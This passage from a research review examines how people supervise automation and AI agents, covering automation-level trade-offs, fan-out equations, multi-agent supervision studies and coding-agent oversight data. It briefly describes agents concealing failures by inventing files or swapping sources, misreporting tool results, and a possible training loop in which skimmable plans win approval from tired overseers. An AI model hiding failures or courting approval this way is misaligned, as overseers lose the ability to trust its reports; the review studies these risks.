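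The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three Berlin researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students got worse at managing faults by hand only if their aid carried out actions as well as recommending them. That result would put the boundary one stage later.

Better evidence for the original boundary comes from an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse with either aid than with none, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended actions. This drop came from following bad advice, though, so it is weak evidence of how well the pilots could fly without an aid they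 were used to.

### Does it hold for professionals?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students with a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), noted that only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most correlations in these four experiments were zero. In one experiment, routine performance got worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who design and study systems for nuclear control rooms, concluded that the trade-off might predict how students do on simple laboratory tasks but had little support in complex work.

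Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack model themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. A computerised system helped them run test procedures at one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual work. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the model's prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. They said that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

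Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their most important objection was that in the simulated emergency, a valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more.

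Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the crews' own ratings, which showed a reliable trend towards feeling more out of the loop with higher automation. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures.

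The objection about the valve seems decisive for the half of the dispute about failures. The study does show that automating a procedure need not make trained crews worse at handling faults in the plant. That is useful to a station deciding whether to install such a system, but the study doesn't show what crews would do if the system reported an open valve as closed. The ratings are weaker evidence for the other side than Wickens and colleagues suggest, because operators might report feeling out of the loop even if the feeling didn't affect their work.

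In the meta-analysis, only one experiment with professionals, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings.

The icing experiment deserves more weight than either side gave it. It tested commercial pilots in a full-scale simulator, and when the aid gave wrong advice, more automation did more damage to their performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists only a benefit in routine performance for this experiment, because the meta-analysis had no separate category for performance under wrong advice. Although it is a single experiment, it is the closest thing in this dispute to a fair test with professionals, and it supports the lumberjack effect.

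Nobody in the dispute tested Bainbridge's longer-term claim that years of supervision wear down an operator's ability. The life-support study took two sessions on two days, and the nuclear crews already had their licences and skills. Researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer to test the claim.

### Does overseeing AI agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues believe Bainbridge's argument now applies to AI agents, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who leaves work to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and learn the subject, so she becomes less able to spot mistakes. Someone who uses agents from the start may never learn the work well enough to check it. Because she seldom has to step in, the overseer also pays less attention, yet she must be ready to concentrate fully when a consequential decision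 arrives.

The evidence they cite varies a good deal in kind:

- For loss of skill, they cite an observational study at several medical centres of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. It concerns real work by experts, but an observational study cannot exclude every other cause of a decline.
- For changes in the brain, they cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it does not test whether anyone became worse at judging an essay.
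- For poor checking, they cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.
- For agents in particular, they rely largely on the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed and on personal accounts published online. Some of the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

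These sources make it plausible that people check AI output badly and that some skills fade with disuse. They don't establish that supervising an agent causes the decline, because the essay writers and doctors were using AI for their own tasks rather than overseeing an agent. A developer who relies on tests may be as able as ever to read code but unwilling to spend the time, as the model of delegation costs would predict. To separate loss of ability from loss of effort, a researcher could measure how well people find errors in an agent's work when they have time and a reason to look, then measure again after they have supervised agents for some months. Mitchell and colleagues report no such study and call for more research on how oversight degrades in different settings.

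The distinction affects what an employer should do. Better incentives may help someone who has stopped trying, but someone who has lost the skill needs practice or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both problems, including enforced breaks and regular work without AI.

### A loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could change the agents themselves. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users behave. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert one may have studied it and withheld approval. If developers count such approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. People then examine the plans even less, so their next approvals are even less reliable as feedback.

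This can happen without any developer intending it. The developer wants actions that are correct and well checked, but approval is easy to count, and people may approve actions that are wrong or poorly checked. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. Here, the system would score well because a person approved actions they should have rejected or checked more carefully.

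A hypothetical example shows what the loop requires. Suppose an agent can write a frank plan that mentions a risk or a smooth plan that omits it. Alert overseers approve 80% of frank plans and 50% of smooth ones, while tired overseers approve 70% of frank plans and 90% of smooth ones. If *f* is the share of decisions that tired overseers make, smooth plans win more approvals when

0.5(1 − *f*) + 0.9*f* > 0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.7*f*

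which is true when *f* is above 0.6. Below that, approvals still reward frankness, and training on them would make plans easier to oversee. The loop would therefore start only where poor approvals are common enough to outweigh careful ones, and that share will differ between products.

Mitchell and colleagues label the loop "potential". Other researchers have measured parts of it. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing files or replacing sources they could not reach with others. In the work Mitchell and colleagues cite, nobody has traced the whole loop from tired users' approvals through training to an agent that is harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and treat this as another reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective. This shift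 to AI feedback also gives approvals from tired users less influence on training, which would weaken the loop.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the argument that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people will learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. First, a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a plan with many steps. Second, reports of mental decline and wandering attention are already appearing, in addition to the brain study. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. At least one study found that stronger reasoning made models more likely to make up tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool had returned.

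The first answer is the strongest because it identifies a lasting difference in the task. The second shows that some people are having trouble now, which is consistent with their adapting later. The third depends on how people have to adjust. A habit of testing important claims would still help after a change of model, but knowledge of one model's typical mistakes might not.

Experiments suggest that people adapt to imperfect automation when they see it fail. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies in which participants who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. In their own second experiment, failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. Operators of AI agents may have fewer chances to adapt in this way, because agents' reports can hide their failures. Adapting would also correct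 only misplaced trust. An operator who knows exactly when to doubt her agent still needs to understand the work well enough to find and fix the error.

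## How many agents can one person supervise?

An operator who has to understand an agent's work well enough to correct it can supervise only a limited number of agents at once. Robotics researchers call that number fan-out and estimate it from neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring one agent back to acceptable performance.

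### The fan-out equation

Suppose a search robot can work for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes. Each robot then goes through a 12-minute cycle and takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time, so she can help six robots in turn before the first one needs her again. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, fan-out (FO) is:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived this equation from "robot attention demand", the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is 1 divided by this fraction, which is 2/12 in the example. They used a curve of how a robot's effectiveness declines after a person last attended to it, and defined neglect time as the time until effectiveness drops below the minimum that the task allows. Neglect time therefore depends on the task as well as the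 robot, and the same robot has a shorter neglect time in a more cluttered building.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) instead divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and it equals neglect time plus any interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time includes all of the interaction time and the result matches the equation above. A factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up has an activity time equal to its neglect time. If the search robot also stood still while the operator helped it, its fan-out would be 10/2, or 5, because the sixth robot, the one she is helping, would be idle.

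Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time directly. They placed simulated robots at random in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The times were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end and set short goals that they trusted the robot to reach. How long an operator neglects a robot therefore depends partly on how much she trusts it.

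They then tested the equation in races with prize money. Eight people at a time searched mazes for 10 targets, and each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use. The simplest type of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around nearby obstacles. All three types had the same controls, so if interaction time depends on the controls, dividing activity time by fan-out should give the same figure for each type.

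| Robot type | Fan-out (average number active) | Activity time | Activity time ÷ fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The figures in the last column did not differ significantly. They are roughly the average time between commands, because the number of active robots equals the command rate multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot going. People therefore gave commands at nearly the same pace whichever robots they had, and the better robots got further on each command.

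Two further races showed limits of the equation. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised the last figure by about 25% for the two better robots but by 46% for the simple ones, although all three shared the same controls. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the time per command fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Their explanation is that each additional robot makes every interaction longer, because before an operator can solve a robot's problem and give a command, she has to look over all the robots, choose one and recall what it was doing. An estimate of fan-out based on the interaction time for a single robot will therefore be too high for a large group.

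### Waiting for the operator

The equation assumes that help begins as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three reasons why a vehicle may have to wait. The operator may be working out what to do about it, she may be busy with another vehicle, or she may not have noticed that it needs her. They counted the first wait as part of interaction time and added the other two to the equation as WT:

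FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this is the same as the original equation. In the example, a 2-minute wait reduces the number of robots from 6 to 3.5 (10/4 + 1).

The new equation counts each minute a vehicle waits as a minute of the operator's time. That is reasonable when she hasn't noticed a problem, because she isn't helping any other vehicle. It is less reasonable when vehicles queue, because she is then working on another vehicle, and the equation already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

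In an experiment to estimate the waits, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Waits averaged 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on a solution, 35.0 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Some people forgot about an aircraft circling over its target, and others let one fly into a threat area. Waits caused by these lapses of situation awareness made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

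Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave. The drop was 36% even with management by exception, where the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The operators who struggled most had a computer that pointed out upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

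These percentages are rough, because only three people used each version of the computer support. They are also calculated rather than observed. Everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, so the experiment did not show how many aircraft people could supervise before they began to fail.

### Agents that depend on one another

Both equations assume that each agent works independently. Coordination demand measures how far a task departs from this assumption. It is the share of an agent's neglect time that the operator must spend on other agents to keep the group coordinated. If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes but its partner needs the operator for 4 of them, the coordination demand is 0.4. It reaches 1 when an operator steers two robots by hand to push a single box, because the box stops as soon as she neglects them both. If she can give each robot a destination and let them move together,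 she regains some free time.

Dependence between agents can also make every interaction longer. Suppose the operator has to check each agent's work against the others', which adds half a minute to an interaction for each other agent. With four agents, an interaction takes 3.5 minutes instead of 2. Helping the other three then takes 10.5 minutes, but each agent can work alone for only 10. She can therefore manage only three agents, half as many as when they were independent.

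Software developers run into this problem when two coding agents edit the same file. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eleven of them divided up the code and the tasks so that agents would not change each other's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

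### Helping the wrong agent

An operator may have enough time for all her agents but divide it poorly among them. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues asked 16 people to run simulated search missions with two, four, six and eight robots. Participants had eight minutes to bring objects out of an unfamiliar building, and lost a point for every robot still inside when time ran out. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight.

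Operators scored lower with eight robots than with six, even though they could have left two of the eight outside. Three people did this, but most sent in more robots than they could handle, then spent the last minute ordering robots out empty-handed and still lost some. People may therefore choose to run more agents than they can supervise well.

Crandall and colleagues next built a model of the mission to work out which robot an operator should help at each moment. It predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed its choices. In a second experiment, 12 people each ran eight robots in three ways: choosing for themselves, seeing the model's suggestions, and letting the computer choose. Scores did not differ significantly, and the average was lowest when the computer chose. Each interaction also took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer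 chose than when people chose for themselves, partly because people had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not picked. Choosing which robot to help seems to be part of how people keep track of the group.

An alert can point out a problem and let the operator decide what to do. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested such alerts on 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. Unless the person redirected it within six seconds, it either stopped or corrected itself. Everyone could see the drift on a map, and in half of the sessions a warning icon also appeared beside the robot's name.

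When people supervised six robots, the median number of stops per session was two without warnings and zero with them. Warnings also cut the average time people took to redirect a drifting robot by about 2.1 seconds with six robots and 1.0 second with three. With warnings, people reacted to problems among six robots about as quickly as among three.

This suggests that good alerts can remove much of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell attributed to unnoticed problems. But the robots were an easy case. Problems arose at the same rate in both groups, so people with six robots had more to watch but no more problems to fix. The program also had each robot's planned path, so it could detect when a robot left it. An AI agent that has misunderstood its instructions may keep working without triggering an alert.

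### AI agents that need checking after each run

Most of the robots in these studies needed help when they got stuck. An AI agent that writes code or a report may finish without any help, but someone still has to check the result, and a longer run usually leaves more to check. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operator spends 2 minutes giving instructions and then half a minute checking for every minute the agent worked. Interaction time is then:

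IT = 2 + 0.5 × NT

For a 10-minute run, interaction time is 7 minutes and fan-out is 17/7, or about 2.4. The table compares this agent with one that always needs 2 minutes of attention.

| Length of run (minutes) | Fan-out if IT is always 2 | Fan-out if IT = 2 + 0.5 × NT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.43 |
| 30 | 16 | 2.76 |
| 60 | 31 | 2.88 |
| 240 | 121 | 2.97 |

Fan-out in the last column can never exceed 3, however long the agent runs. In general, if each minute of the agent's work takes *c* minutes to check, the limit is 1 + 1/*c*, so it rises only when the work becomes quicker to check. Halving the checking time to a quarter of a minute per minute of work raises the limit to 5. The limit of 3 is generous because it includes the agent whose work the operator is checking. If that agent sits idle during the check, no more than two agents are working on average.

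Olsen and Goodrich warned that a longer neglect time, the time a robot can work alone, can come with more interaction effort. They imagined a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saved. With AI agents, much of the extra effort comes after the run.

The half-minute in the illustration is invented, and the real figure depends on how carefully the operator checks. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Reading everything an agent wrote would therefore take six to nine minutes for each minute of output, and the operator couldn't keep even one agent busy. Anyone who runs several agents at once must be skipping most of what the agents write. An operator can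 also raise her apparent fan-out by checking less, so a claim that someone supervises ten agents means little without a standard for how good the agents' work has to be.

### What happens when people run several AI agents

Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three coding agents at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each had tried was generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The limit in the illustration also happens to be three, but this isn't evidence for its invented checking time. The developers mostly started extra agents to use the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for the first.

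All 14 developers said that running agents in parallel created extra work. One could not remember what they had told an agent to do by the time they got back to it. Developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed immediate attention, and some came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell found the same kind of unnoticed wait with aircraft.

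Supervising agents can be mentally demanding even when the agents save work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all the developers reported both. The survey did not separate people who ran one agent from those who ran several.

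BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, published in *Harvard Business Review*. The researchers asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

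According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

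The drop after three tools doesn't measure fan-out, because someone can use four tools one after another or run ten agents inside a single tool. Workers estimated their own productivity, and those who use four tools may have different jobs from those who use two. The question about fatigue covered ordinary use as well as oversight, and it asked people to judge the cause of their own tiredness. The survey shows that a noticeable minority of workers feel overloaded by AI, but not how many agents caused the overload or whether the work suffered.

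Experiments can control how many agents a person supervises, but those with AI agents have so far studied other questions. The closest is *ParallelPilot*, in which sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with their usual kind of tools and one with a planning aid and a dashboard that showed which agents were running, finished or waiting for an answer. With the planning aid and dashboard, the most agents they ran at once averaged 3.25, up from 2.31, and they completed an average of 5.69 of six tasks in 20 minutes, up from 4.19. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

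The figure of 3.25 is not an upper limit, because participants chose how many agents to run and the tasks left little room for more. Two of the six tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only about four agents could work at once without conflict. Olsen and Wood called this task saturation. Participants did not have to review code or merge it into the project, which removed much of the checking that would limit fan-out in real work.

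*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines groups of AI agents that share one person's limited attention. Each agent must choose whether to look for missing information itself, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't need that information. But the case study used a script that always answered correctly in place of a person, so it doesn't show how many agents a human could supervise.

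No controlled study appears to have measured how many current AI agents one person can supervise while also checking their work. Researchers could adapt the design of Crandall and colleagues' first experiment, giving the same people two, four, six and eight agents in turn, with enough independent tasks to keep every agent busy. They would need to count the correct work each person accepted and subtract points for the faulty work that person let through, much as the robot study subtracted points for robots left in the building.

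## How do people monitor an agent that works on one person's tasks?

An agent in the individual-support role should be the easiest kind to supervise, because the person who sets the goal also knows the context, receives the result and loses most if it is bad. The traveller flying to Athens can decide for herself whether a night in Memphis is acceptable, and nobody else relies on the booking until she passes it on. But she still has to convey what she knows to the agent and notice when its work departs from it. She must usually do this while busy with something else, since she delegated the task to free up her time.

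### Steering a route planner

The MokSAF route-planning experiment shows how much depends on how a person steers an agent. *Task Characteristics and Intelligent Aiding* (Lenox, Lewis and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment's planners as assisting individual commanders. This fits how people used the planners better than Lewis and colleagues' classification of them as modified teammates, because each commander gave the planner her own instructions and answered for her own route.

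Twenty-five teams of three friends or acquaintances from two Pittsburgh universities took part. Ten teams had the autonomous planner, which computed whole routes; ten had the cooperative one, which worked within a corridor the commander sketched; and five had the critic, which only checked hand-drawn routes. After half an hour of training, each team ran two 15-minute missions. Every commander chose the vehicles for a platoon and planned its route. Together, the platoons had to arrive with a required mix of vehicles and avoid one another's paths.

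Teams with either active planner found shorter routes, met earlier and used less fuel than teams with the critic. In the harder mission, no team with the critic had a valid plan when its members first shared their routes, and only two of the five had one by the end. The drawing tool may have caused much of this, because commanders had to click in their routes point by point on a highly magnified map, where they ran into obstacles they hadn't seen or strayed off roads into slow terrain. The result is therefore weak evidence against critiquing itself.

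The comparison between the two active planners is more informative, because they used the same route-finding algorithm and produced routes of about the same length. The autonomous planner was better for getting a first plan quickly. In the harder mission, several teams with the cooperative planner lacked complete plans when they first shared routes, though all of them had good ones by the end. Payne, Lenox and colleagues report in *Agent-Based Team Aiding in a Time Critical Task* that teams whose agent found the routes shared their first ones after two to three minutes, while teams that drew routes by hand took more than five.

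Users of the autonomous planner were often frustrated that they could steer it only by marking areas to avoid, and they coordinated less well with their teammates. The clearest difference was in the choice of vehicles, which neither planner helped with. In the harder mission, one commander could help the team most by bringing slow vehicles that used a lot of fuel and arriving slightly late. Commanders with the cooperative planner were more willing to make this sacrifice. In the easier mission, the difference in vehicle choice was not significant.

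Lenox and colleagues think that sketching a corridor made commanders consider routes, vehicles and their teammates' paths together, and so notice how each affected the others. Commanders with the autonomous planner could treat these as separate problems, a loss of situation awareness that Lenox and colleagues saw as a possible hazard of bringing agents into teams. In *Agent-Based Aiding for Individual and Team Planning Tasks*, Lenox, Payne and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that the cooperative planner made routes easier to change, which left people more time to choose vehicles. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers left open whether cooperative planning would work better with other agents and tasks.

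The route planners also show that an operator can check only some of an agent's work herself. Payne and colleagues note that people can easily draw and inspect a route on a map but find it very hard to calculate its length or fuel consumption. A commander could see at once that a route passed too close to a village, but she had to rely on the agent to determine whether a shorter route existed.

### What users of a coding agent do

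MokSAF commanders had to use the planner they were given, but users of today's coding agents can largely decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this supervision in millions of interactions with its coding agent Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on its models. It divided Claude Code sessions into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

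The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and most turns are short enough for a user to wait for the result. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Staying attentive is mainly a problem in the small share of turns that run long.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asks for approval before it writes any file or runs any shell command, but users can turn these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

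Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The explanation is plausible, because a user who has turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad step and has to interrupt instead. But if interruptions partly replace refusals, they would rise even if experienced users didn't watch more closely.

Longer turns could also raise the share of turns that users interrupt, because each one gives the user more to object to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice at a task led to about 5 actions on average and a prompt from an expert to about 12. If new users of Claude Code had turns of 5 actions and experienced users had turns of 12, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and experienced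 users 0.75 times (9% ÷ 12). Interruptions per action would fall by a quarter even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled. This is only a possibility, since an expert at a task may be new to Claude Code.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings lead new users to approve each action.

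For agents built by other companies, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as one command or one message sent. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Even if both explanations are right, people would still be supervising complex tasks the least, although mistakes are hardest to find there.

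These percentages could be too high or too low. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls. A manual check showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. But Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. The data come from one company that sells these agents, and its conclusion that regulators should not require approval of every action suits its business. That is no reason to reject the conclusion, but it makes independent data more valuable.

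*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They objected roughly ten times as often once a turn was over, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. These developers supervised the agent mainly by evaluating each short piece of work after it was done.

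Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies covered different users and dates, and may have defined a request for clarification differently. Until someone explains the gap, an operator shouldn't rely on the agent to stop when it is unsure.

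Frequent objections don't guarantee good oversight. Users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code as in sessions where they shared the writing with it. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in the shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that users can object to about half of an agent's work and still miss security weaknesses.

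A user's knowledge of the task seems to matter more than a background in programming. In Anthropic's later study, sessions with apparent novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Among sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations succeeded almost as often as those in them (29% against 34%).

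This supports the idea that supervision is simpler when the operator knows the context. However, Claude rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. People who supervised well would therefore tend to be rated as experts, so part of the connection comes from how expertise was measured. The same study found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, so they mostly have to monitor the agent's choice of method.

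### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers help explain why people step in so much more often after a turn than during one. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work later.

People control an agent beforehand through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a file in the project that explained it to the agent, and constantly improved the file. Another maintained a list of things the agent must never delete. Others accepted the defaults, and one had no say in how the agent working on their tasks was set up because a different team had done it.

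In joint planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent, then questioned and revised it before any work began. When an agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and let the agent do the rest. This resembles sketching a corridor for the cooperative route planner. The developer decides the most important part, and so learns enough about the solution to notice when the agent departs from it.

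Developers rarely monitored agents live, and doing so was not always worth the effort. One developer found that an agent did not recover after being corrected partway through a run, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. If correcting an agent mid-run takes almost as much effort as rerunning it, an operator has little reason to watch a short run that she can review at the end.

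People reviewed the results more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on the developer's explanation of how it worked. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. For work between these extremes, developers relied on four shortcuts.

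The most efficient approach was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That position is coherent, but agents often write the tests too. In the earlier example of a route from X to Y with a break at T, a test based on the agent's narrow understanding would confirm that the route stopped at T, and the code would pass.

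Developers also relied on the agent's plan, which is much quicker to read than code, though the agent may not follow it. Others skimmed the output for anything that looked wrong. One developer checked all the function names and questioned any that didn't seem to belong, a method that works well for spotting oddities but is unlikely to catch a plausible mistake.

The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent on subjects the operator didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. Another gave two agents the same request and was more confident when their answers matched. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but models trained on similar material may make the same ones. An operator who doesn't know the subject also can't judge the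 work from her own knowledge, which is the main advantage of this role.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That view is reasonable up to a point, because a quick check that catches most errors can be more useful than a thorough one that takes longer than the task.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. In the 2026 survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, though that could include just a quick glance. Of the 21 experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

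People outside programming also divide their attention. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studied people using a design agent that let them edit its work while it was running. In 29.8% of 255 turns, they left it to work alone from the start, and in 14% they only watched.

### The right answer by the wrong method

All the shortcuts depend on bad work being visibly bad in a test, a plan or the output. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe cases where it wasn't. They observed a computational biology lab whose staff were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. Passi also worked on the developer interviews and on the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so these three sources are less independent than they might appear.

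One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin of error, and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed how the agent had reached those figures, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

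Suppose an agent has to report the average speed of three flies but measures only the middle one. If the flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second, the agent reports the correct average of 10, and a check of that result would find nothing wrong. If the flies in the next recording move at 6, 10 and 17, the true average is 11, but the agent still reports 10. It has also discarded the differences between flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether the light had a real effect.

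Another task was to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher could quickly check the labels by plotting the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. A plot in which they don't reveals an error early. But he also described an error that this check would miss. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot looks normal, but if a leg spends 10 frames on the ground and 10 in the air, one label in ten is wrong.

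An operator might prevent such errors by specifying the method in advance, and the laboratory debated how much to specify. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. One supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would give the agent the solution, so its success would be weak evidence of its ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but it produced more text with the maximal prompt and therefore cost more to run.

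A scientist who only wants the work done needn't worry about giving away the solution, but she has to foresee what could go wrong. She could rule out the one-fly shortcut by specifying "average each fly first", though few people would think to do so.

Passi and Singh conclude that an operator can't intervene meaningfully without enough knowledge of the agent and the ability to observe and control it. Their cases support this, but they are evidence about evaluation more than about live monitoring, because the laboratory ran the agents as tests and examined the records afterwards. Passi and Singh also don't report how often such errors occurred, which would affect the routine a laboratory needs.

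### Is intervening when needed better oversight?

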